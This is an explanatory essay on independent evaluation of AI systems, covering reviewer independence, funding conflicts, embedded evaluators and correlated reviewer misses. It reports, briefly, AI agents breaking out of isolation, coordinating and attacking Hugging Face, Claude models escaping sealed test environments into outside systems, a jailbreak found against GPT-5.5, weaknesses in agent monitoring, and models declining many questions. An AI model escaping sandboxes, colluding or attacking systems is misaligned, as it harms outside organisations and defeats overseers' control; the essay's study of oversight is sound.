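# Independent evaluation of AI systems: separate reviewers, disagreements and disclosure

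## Builders, reviewers and the kinds of check

An independent evaluation of an AI system is a check of the system, or of a company's claims about it, by someone outside the company who relies on the evidence rather than the company's account. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs trained on huge quantities of text that can hold conversations and write software. A model that a company connects to other software can also work as an *agent*, running commands, opening web pages and moving files with only occasional human supervision.

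The *builder* is the company, team or person that made the system (many sources say "developer"). The *reviewer* is whoever checks it (often called an "evaluator" or "assessor"). A review is independent when the builder does not control its questions, methods or conclusions. That depends on who picks the tests, sets the scope and schedule, and pays for the review. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to give reviewers deeper access, most outside checks still rely on public information and on products that anyone can use.

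### One claim, from test to publication

Suppose a builder wants to tell the public that its new model "does not take actions outside its task". For example, a model told to fix a bug in one program would not also search a nearby folder for passwords. No test can establish that this is always true, so the builder instead counts how many times, in 300 simulated jobs, the model accessed a file, account or machine that the job did not require.

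An outsider could already question at this stage whether reading a neighbouring folder counts as straying, or whether 300 coding jobs are any guide to a model that will also handle people's email. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on practice among its member companies, calls this inspection "methodology review". It gives the example of asking whether a hacking exercise measures real attacking skill or only a knack for puzzles. The reviewer can do this from documents alone, but will not catch mistakes that appear only when the tests run.

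A reviewer can also check the *harness*, the software that provides the model's prompts, tools and memory during a test and limits its time and attempts. If the harness gives the model no network connection, the model cannot reach anyone else's computer, so a count of zero intrusions is no evidence about what it would do with a connection. The reviewer can read the harness code or, better, test the model in their own harness.

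*Elicitation* is a tester's effort to get a model to show the most it can do. The British government's AI Security Institute lists the usual methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*: better prompts, different settings, extra training on similar tasks, more tools, and ways around the safeguards. The institute says its own efforts fall far short of what a determined user might achieve. A tester who tunes the model on the same tasks used for scoring, however, will overrate it.

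Testing the claim about staying on task takes a corresponding effort to tempt the agent off it. The jobs should be hard to finish honestly, with a shortcut just outside the permitted area. A builder that sets only easy jobs will get a clean result because the agent has little reason to stray. The model's reasoning settings also matter. In the system card for its August update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran safety tests, such as those on disallowed content and mental health, at the model's lowest reasoning settings, because most use looks like that, and ran capability tests at maximum effort. That is reasonable for chat, but a result from the lowest setting wouldn't show how an agent behaves when it works for hours at full effort.

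Every run produces a *transcript*, the full record of what the model wrote and did. Another language model often marks the 300 transcripts against a list of criteria. The AI Security Institute calibrates its automatic graders against scores from human experts. A reviewer who has only the totals has to trust the marking, because marking the runs again requires the transcripts.

If a model strays in none of 300 jobs, its rate of straying is probably below 1 per cent on similar jobs. A model that strays in 1 per cent of jobs would have only about a 5 per cent chance of completing all 300 without straying (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). But a rate of 1 per cent would still mean straying in 10,000 of a million jobs.

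The tested model may also differ from the released one, because builders keep adjusting safeguards until launch. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way past GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration.

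Last, the builder publishes a *system card*, the document that accompanies a model and reports its tests and risks. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that system cards can give few details of how the builder reached the results. During drafting, "no such action in 300 simulated jobs" can also turn into "does not take actions outside its task". A reviewer can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. After release, anyone can try the product, but only through what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access, which means typing something in and seeing what comes out. The best evidence about whether the model stays within its task may be the builder's logs of its own staff using it on real work for weeks before the launch, and public testers can't see those logs.

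### Evaluation, verification, audit, red teaming

People in the field use "evaluation" and "verification" loosely. Brundage and colleagues define *evaluation* as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it, and *verification* as confirming whether one specific claim is true. For example, an evaluator measures how often a model strays, whereas a verifier starts with the claim that it strayed in none of 300 trials and checks whether that is true.

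An *audit* covers the whole organisation. A qualified outsider reviews its activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the information is accurate or that the company meets a standard. An auditor of an AI company would want to know who is told when a transcript shows a model misbehaving, whether unflattering runs stay on record, and whether anyone who is told can stop a release. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a test of one component as though it settled the risk from the whole company. A model can pass every test in its public form while the builder's own researchers run it with the safeguards off.

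*Red teaming* is the deliberate attempt to provoke a failure. Experts at the AI Security Institute either walk the model through the fixed steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or give it an open goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far it goes. One provoked failure is enough to refute a claim such as "does not take actions outside its task", but the weight of an unsuccessful attempt depends on the skill and time that went into it. The institute estimates that a round of automated tests with reporting takes one to two weeks, and that the most intensive tier, which includes full expert red teaming, takes several weeks. Outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade Research told NPR, so the time available may determine which kind of check they do.

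Readers can't tell what an outside firm did just from seeing its name in a system card. The Frontier Model Forum separates three jobs. Outsiders may confirm the builder's work, for instance by re-running its tests with identical prompts and scoring; they may examine the same safety claim with their own methods; or they may contribute expertise the builder lacks, say in biology. The Forum concedes that contributing expertise is less about evaluating claims. The definition in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) covers evaluations that "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety, which is much narrower than an audit of the company. None of these checks certifies a system as safe, and the AI Security Institute thinks the science is too young for anyone to give confident assurance of safety.

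### Who does the checking

The builder's own team knows the system best and has full access to it, but it answers to people who want to release it. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early, and to groupthink, where members of close-knit teams keep their doubts to themselves.

A customer, such as a bank deciding whether to give the model access to its accounts, has its own money at stake and so has good reason to be sceptical. But it tests for its own purposes, usually sees only the product, and has little reason to publish its results. Few customers have the skill to test well, and Brundage and colleagues give this as one argument for shared outside audits.

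A third party neither builds the system nor buys it. Third parties include government institutes, nonprofits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, in Berkeley, California), and commercial firms. Rival builders are harder to classify. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that the two companies announced in August 2025 that they had run their own safety tests on each other's public models. Neither company controlled the other's tests, but each was evaluating a competitor.

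### Where the practice came from

Other fields adopted independent review before AI did. NASA set up a programme of independent verification and validation in 1993, after the inquiry into the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and a National Research Council study had called for it. Engineers separate from the development team check the requirements, code and tests of critical software. Financial audit is much older. British law required companies to appoint auditors in 1844, and American securities laws of the 1930s introduced certification of accounts by independent accountants. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and disciplines them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, and observe that in many industries outside scrutiny began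 only after a disaster.

Independent evaluation of language models is only a few years old. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its release. In May 2023 the White House announced a public evaluation of models from eight companies at the hacker conference DEF CON. According to Scale AI's *Building Trust in AI*, Scale was to build the testing platform. Britain's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, began work in November 2023 and soon agreed on joint testing with an American counterpart. In answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named both institutes and three private laboratories, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, as outside testers that added a layer of validation for key risks.

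### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code for much of the field. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined the attack. Researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack at OpenAI's invitation. Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into the real systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

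On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that builders should slow down. He also asked them to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside reviewers who work for a period inside the builder's offices and systems, with "ongoing, employee-like access" (Engadget, *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same. Six days later, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first such evaluator and acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. That day more than 100 researchers signed a letter asking that the evaluators be "meaningfully independent" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). OpenAI followed on 22 September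 with four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including a provision for time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September. One of its pledges, as quoted by NPR, is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

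The first results and contracts came in the autumn. On 22 October METR and Redwood published a summary of a pilot inside OpenAI that ran from 21 July to 11 August. They found several new weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its agents but had not verified the repairs, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. On 5 November METR reported from inside Anthropic that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. One of Anthropic's founders, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), described that work as separate from the embedded programme and said Anthropic had redacted a lot.

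On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would begin work. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will look at alignment (whether a model does what people intend) and at monitoring, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will help debug models during training, chiefly for OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire's role sounds more like lending expertise than checking claims. Many safety researchers thought the arrangement fell well short of Altman's promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

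Apollo's assignment comes closest to the claim about staying on task. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, reproduces the four statements Apollo will examine, including "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use." OpenAI has promised Apollo training data, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour for the first stage.

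## What makes a reviewer independent

Apollo, METR and Accenture will all work inside the companies they review, on terms that those companies have agreed to. Engineers who check critical software have dealt with similar arrangements for decades. Their standard for the job, IEEE 1012, has an appendix on independence, in which IEEE (2005), the engineers' professional body, splits the idea into three parts that a reviewer can have or lack separately. (That is the text of the 2004 edition. IEEE (2017) lists a 2016 edition as the active one.)

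### Methods, decisions and money

*Technical independence* means that the reviewers had no part in building the software and work out for themselves what problem the software should solve and how it solves it. People who are close to a design tend to overlook subtle errors in it. The reviewers should also have their own test tools. If a separate tool would cost too much, they may share the developer's, but they must first test it for faults that could hide faults in the product. With language models, the obvious shared tool is the harness. A reviewer who uses the builder's harness to count how often an agent strays should first deliberately make the agent stray and check whether the harness records it.

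*Managerial independence* means that the reviewers belong to a separate organisation and choose which parts of the system to test, which techniques to use, when to test and which problems to pursue. They report their findings to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time, without needing anyone's approval first. A reviewer whom the builder allows to test only the chat product, in the last week before launch, lacks managerial independence even if it wrote every test itself.

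*Financial independence* means that someone other than the developer controls the review's budget. IEEE's concern is that when a project runs late, someone will move the testing money into development and leave the review half-finished. The National Academies warned of the same danger in their assessment of Space Shuttle software. They argued that large changes and tight deadlines call for more checking, but that deadlines and small budgets push managers to cut it.

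All this assumes that the software has a buyer, whom IEEE relies on to protect the reviewer. A space agency, for example, orders a program from one firm, hires another to check it, and reads what both of them send. A company that builds a language model for general sale has no such buyer. It commissions the review itself, often pays for it, and is the first to see the findings.

### Five grades, and two meanings of "embedded"

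IEEE grades five common arrangements on each of the three parts.

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | An outside firm that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
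| Internal | The developer's staff, preferably from outside the project | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's staff, checking that colleagues follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations generally require the classical form of independent review when a failure could kill people. In the modified form, the main contractor picks both the firms that help build the system and the firm that checks it, so the checkers answer to a company whose work they are checking. In the integrated form, reviewers attend the developers' inspections and comment on unfinished work, so the developers hear about problems quickly. However, the reviewers may start to see the system as the developers do.

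"Embedded" has two different meanings here. In IEEE's vocabulary, an embedded team consists of the developer's own employees and is the least independent of the five forms. Amodei's embedded evaluators are outsiders who, according to Anthropic, will observe models during training, follow the company's decisions about how it builds and releases them, and talk to its staff. The closest form in the table is the integrated one. But integrated reviewers rate highly on managerial and financial independence only because they control their own agenda and someone other than the developer controls their budget. An outside firm that the developer pays and directs would rank much closer to the bottom.

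Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) uses a coarser scale, based only on contracts. In-house work is first-party, contracted work is second-party, and only research with no contract is third-party. An embedded evaluator working under an agreement with the builder is therefore second-party, whether or not money changes hands. Researchers with no contract have the most freedom but the least access to the system. They may also be breaking terms of service that forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, so Stanford CRFM wants builders to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith.

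### In fact and in appearance

Accountants distinguish *independence in fact* from *independence in appearance*, and the profession's international ethics code requires both. Independence in fact, which the code calls independence of mind, means that the auditor reaches her conclusion without letting outside influences compromise her judgement. Independence in appearance means that she avoids circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that her judgement had been compromised. An auditor married to the client's finance director therefore has to hand the job to someone else, even if she is scrupulous.

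Readers of an audit can't know the auditor's motives or redo the audit, but they can see the auditor's relationships. A visible conflict of interest therefore makes the audit less valuable, even when the work is honest. However, a reviewer with no ties to anybody can still be lazy or keen to please.

### How each part fails by itself

Suppose a university group with its own grant, free to choose what it studies, repeats the 300 simulated jobs from the claim about staying on task. It uses the builder's harness, which has no network connection, and counts no intrusions, just as the builder did. Nobody paid or pressured the group to reach this result, but it was not technically independent because it reused the tool that hid the error.

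SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, lacked managerial independence when it evaluated GPT-6 Astra. It chooses its own methods, controls its own analysis and never accepts money that depends on the results, but it could not choose its schedule. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with the model before release, but it got four, as NPR found in the nonprofit's disclosure. AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluation groups have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment to fit the four days.

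The standard example of a reviewer without financial independence is Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen was a separate firm with its own staff and methods, but it also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, blame those fees for Andersen's decision to ignore signs of fraud. IEEE's test of who controls the review budget might not have caught this, because the pressure came through a different contract. Any definition of financial independence for AI has to cover the reviewer's other business with the builder as well as the fee for the review.

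### Whether payment changes findings

Enron is a single, famous case. The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state required many industrial plants to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution, whom each plant chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test an alternative.

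The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants to stay under the old system. At the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Technicians later repeated the readings at a sample of plants, and the auditors under the new system knew this would happen. In the second year, those auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

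Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. The auditors' figures bunched suspiciously just under the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. In response, the plants cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

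The trial introduced the central pool, random assignment, the repeat measurements and the bonus together, so its results are evidence for the combination but don't show how much of the improvement came from each.

Part of this carries over well to AI. In the old Gujarat system, the party under inspection picked and paid the inspector, and a builder hires an evaluator the same way. But the Gujarat auditors were reporting a number that anyone with the right instrument could check. An AI evaluator has to judge whether the jobs were hard enough, or whether an odd action counts as straying, and an interested party could skew these judgements with much less risk of exposure. If anything, I expect the influence of money to be harder to detect in AI, though nobody has run the experiment.

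The Gujarat scheme's remedy is harder to apply to AI. Repeat measurements need a stable quantity and an agreed way to measure it. Random assignment needs many interchangeable auditors, but Andrew Freedman of the policy nonprofit Fathom estimated to NPR that the whole field of AI evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Very few of them can test for risks such as biological weapons. The Gujarat scheme also had the backing of a regulator, whereas in most places an AI company can refuse access to an assigned evaluator it dislikes.

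### Accenture at Anthropic

Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, is also one of its biggest business partners. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude and that tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in its largest deployment yet. The partners agreed to invest together in a centre for designing new products, and they sell to banks, hospitals and governments. Accenture also advertises a cybersecurity platform that the two companies launched together.

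The evaluation contract came nine months later and will be led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Each side expects to put in at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, and it said in the same announcement that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) is mainly about this combination.

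The open letter of 18 September, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, sets a more specific test than IEEE does. The Straits Times quotes the signatories' minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, and the evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business with them" and accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings. The signatories did not rule out all fees, so a flat fee from Anthropic would meet these conditions, but the joint business group would not.

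I think the signatories raised the right concern. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of one evaluation contract. But its consultants are telling hospitals that Claude is ready for them, and if Faculty's evaluators found that it wasn't, Accenture's own sales would suffer. Separating Faculty from the sales teams might help. When NPR asked about the conflict, Anthropic did not reply and Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, neither of which mentions it.

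The case for the arrangement is that Anthropic wanted to start quickly and values Accenture's knowledge of how large organisations use AI. The deal is also not exclusive. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic will bring in other evaluators and Accenture will do similar work for other builders. Having several clients makes a reviewer less dependent on any one of them, but the benefit is smaller here because Accenture had announced a similar sales partnership with OpenAI only days before the one with Anthropic (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025).

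On IEEE's scale, Faculty's financial independence is poor. Its managerial independence depends on who sets its agenda and who can withhold its reports. Its technical independence could still be good, because its staff did not build Claude, and they may find many problems if they write their own tests. But readers will have trouble knowing how much weight to give a report that finds none.

### FrontierMath and its sponsor

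A conflict of interest can also go undisclosed. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems for testing models. OpenAI had paid for it, but few people outside the two organisations knew this until 20 December. That day, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a striking FrontierMath score, which outsiders later questioned, and Epoch added an acknowledgement of the funding to its paper.

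During a dispute in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, conceded that its contract with OpenAI had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians writing the problems. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, but had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch planned to use a set of problems that it held back as an independent check.

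Money could hardly have biased the marking, since an answer to one of these problems is either right or wrong. But the contract kept Epoch silent and gave OpenAI early access to the solutions. The silence was a managerial failure, because Epoch could not decide when to publish a fact about its own work. The access was a different kind of problem, because a sponsor who has the answer key can gain an advantage even if the examiner is honest. Disclosure on the first day would have dealt with the silence but left OpenAI with the answer key, which is why the held-back problems mattered more than the apology.

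### Rivals testing each other

OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models in the summer of 2025. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could see more of the underlying model's behaviour. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude to cooperate with simulated misuse.

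The two companies' tests of each other's models were highly independent by IEEE's definitions. The testers had no part in building the models, chose their own tests, and spent their own money. But each company profits when the other looks bad, and the three parts of the definition don't cover that conflict of interest. More distance between the companies wouldn't remove it, because they would still compete in the same market.

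Each company could just as easily have been too lenient, because it knew its rival was writing a report too. The most persuasive findings are therefore those that go against the tester's interest. Anthropic reported that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better in its tests overall, and readers can take that nearly at face value, but an outside reviewer needs to confirm its criticisms of GPT-4o.

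The exercise also depended on goodwill. At about the time the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general commercial access to Claude over a dispute about its terms of use. It promised to keep access open for safety tests, but it could have ended that too. Rivals may also share blind spots if they train similar models in similar ways, and competition will not expose an error that both of them make.

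### The nonprofit that takes no fee

METR seems to be independent of the AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. CNBC (2026) reports that it took none from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that donors had recently promised it about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024.

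METR can't buy unreleased models, so it relies on AI companies for access to them. In an older post, *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, the nonprofit said its future as an auditor depended partly on companies' willingness to grant access. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR acknowledged that its work on unreleased models and the free computing it gets from companies encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Some people who worked on the evaluation in question have close personal relationships with company staff, and METR shares a building with employees of AI companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

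Some ties between evaluators and AI developers are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Koivula and Tlaie note that evaluators who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it that they can't yet sell, which is a more tangible problem. Brundage and colleagues want compulsory disclosure of such interests, as well as cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction.

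Access is harder to fix because a reviewer needs more than a login. METR recently assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review the summary and propose edits, though METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide. A reviewer also needs employees who are willing to talk. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two wrote that his former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear would make it harder for any reviewer to get information, however the reviewer is funded.

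By refusing fees, METR removes the most direct way for AI companies to influence it. A reviewer with its own income can reject bad terms, but it then gets no access to the systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

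### Who else could pay

Freedman worries that evaluators who depend on fees from AI developers will, as he told CNBC, "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. As a compromise, SecureBio lets some companies cover its costs, refuses money for other reviews, and discloses which reviews were paid for. This is honest, but readers still can't tell how much the money influenced the paid reviews.

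Koivula and Tlaie propose a *pooled fund*. The leading builders would each pay in a small share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05 per cent, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. On annual spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, that comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. (Anthropic's pledge alongside Accenture works out at about $200 million a year, so the sum is affordable.) The scheme copies the most promising feature of the Gujarat trial, which is that no plant could choose or reward its own inspector. One objection is that the builders could still act together and stop paying into a fund that embarrassed them. Competitors who pool money also attract antitrust scrutiny, which is one reason the proposal puts an outside nonprofit in charge.

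A *levy* is a compulsory version of the same fund. American listed companies must pay a fee towards the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and they cannot withhold it when the board makes things difficult for them. But a levy needs a legislature to pass it and an authority to decide who owes what. The law would also have to define which companies count as builders of advanced AI, and a company just above the threshold would have a strong reason to dispute the definition.

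*Philanthropy* already funds much of the work, including METR's, and needs no new law. Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and too small to fund the whole field. It can also create a new conflict of interest, since people who have grown rich from AI are among the most likely donors to AI safety. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends a mix of company, government and private money in which no single funder is indispensable and no company has a seat on the board. That would make it hard for any one funder to punish an evaluator, but it is unclear who would arrange the funding.

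A *public body* such as Britain's AI Security Institute depends for its budget on ministers rather than AI developers, but ministers may care more about attracting AI investment to their country than about hearing of problems with AI. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone have the expertise, capacity and speed to audit AI systems. They would leave most audits to private firms and nonprofits, under a public "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation.

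Licensing can give reviewers some independence. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, provides for independent verification organisations. Under Fathom's model, these organisations would need a government licence to test builders against safety criteria. California's governor has signed two similar laws, one setting up a framework for such bodies and the other a register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI backed both laws. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that trusted verification would also let insurers price the risk of an AI catastrophe, for which they currently have no independent basis. Insurers would be useful allies because they can lose money if they rely on a report that understates the risk.

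A licensed evaluator risks losing its licence if it approves systems without checking them properly. But if the builder still chooses and pays its evaluator, it can pick the most lenient of the licensed firms. The plants in Gujarat had that freedom under the old system.

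## Why a reviewer should not start from the builder's conclusions

A reviewer who starts from the builder's conclusions can miss everything the builder missed, even if she is honest and protected from pressure by a licence, a separate budget and control over the schedule. For example, she might read "no such action in 300 simulated jobs" in the builder's draft system card on the first morning and spend the rest of the week confirming it.

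Builders miss some faults in their own systems, and a reviewer catches those faults only where her misses differ from the builder's. If she begins from the builder's conclusion, she tends to look where the builder looked, and so tends to miss the same faults. She should therefore form her own view from the evidence and write it down before comparing it with the builder's.

Builders can miss a surprising number of faults. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, the benchmark that OpenAI paid for. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected edition, released in June, addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Epoch ran this review itself, so the episode is not evidence that reviewers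 should be outsiders, but a different kind of check did find many errors that the experts had missed.

### What a second check adds

Suppose the builder misses a share *p* of serious faults, and the reviewer misses the same share. If their misses have nothing to do with each other, both will miss *p*² of the faults. Usually the misses are related, and statisticians describe how closely with a correlation, *r*. It is 0 when the builder's misses tell you nothing about the reviewer's, and 1 when the two miss exactly the same faults. The share that both miss is then

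*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from the correlation. (Score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The variance of that score is *p*(1 − *p*), and *r* times the variance is the covariance, which is the amount by which the joint misses exceed *p*².)

Suppose each checker misses one fault in five (*p* = 0.2) and never raises a false alarm. If 100 of 1,000 systems have a serious fault, the builder gives a clean report to the 900 sound systems and to 20 of the faulty ones. A clean report from the builder therefore lowers the chance of a serious fault from 10 per cent to 20 in 920, or about 2.2 per cent. The reviewer can now help only with the 20 faulty systems the builder missed.

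| Correlation *r* | Faults both miss | Faulty systems the reviewer catches, of the 20 the builder passed | Chance of a serious fault after two clean reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 2.2% |

If the builder's and the reviewer's misses have a correlation of 1, the second clean report adds nothing. At 0.5, a test of the reviewer's skill would still show that she catches 80 per cent of faults in general, but she misses 60 per cent of the faults that got past the builder, which are the only ones that matter here.

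Nobody knows the value of *r* for AI evaluators, and it surely differs from one kind of fault to another. It can rise because one checker steers the other or, without any contact between them, because some faults are harder to spot. Suppose half of all faults are so obvious that nobody misses them, and each checker independently misses 40 per cent of the rest. Each then misses 20 per cent of all faults, and both miss 8 per cent, twice the 4 per cent expected by chance, which corresponds to an *r* of 0.25. A reviewer who leaves the builder's conclusions unread can avoid being steered by them, but the hard faults will be no easier to spot.

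### Programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped that writing programs separately would be enough to make them fail independently. *N-version programming* relies on this assumption. Several people write the same program from one specification, the system runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. On the same assumption, some supporters also proposed testing two versions against each other and accepting any answer on which both agreed, much as a reader might accept two clean reports.

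Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

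Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Most pairs of programs from different universities never failed together, but a few shared many failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. Chance alone would produce an overlap of less than one input. The correlation between those two programs was about 0.59, although their programmers worked on opposite sides of the country.

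Programmers made the same mistakes because they had the same gaps in understanding. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles always gives the same result as comparing the angles, but the results can differ when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs.

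The experiment was limited because most of the programmers were students with under a year's experience outside their degrees, and they all solved the same small problem. It also measured program failures, while this section is about faults that reviewers miss. But people who check work can miss the same things as people who produce it. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, suggest that anyone who writes test cases is likely to make the programmers' common errors too. They cite a later study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures.

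Knight and Leveson's critics, led by the computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that none of the critics' own studies had tested for statistical independence, and that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had collected the same kind of data on 20 other programs and reached the same conclusion as they had. Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), and Lyu had been one of the critics. Interest in N-version programming has revived now that language models can write many versions cheaply, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, though models may share errors as well.

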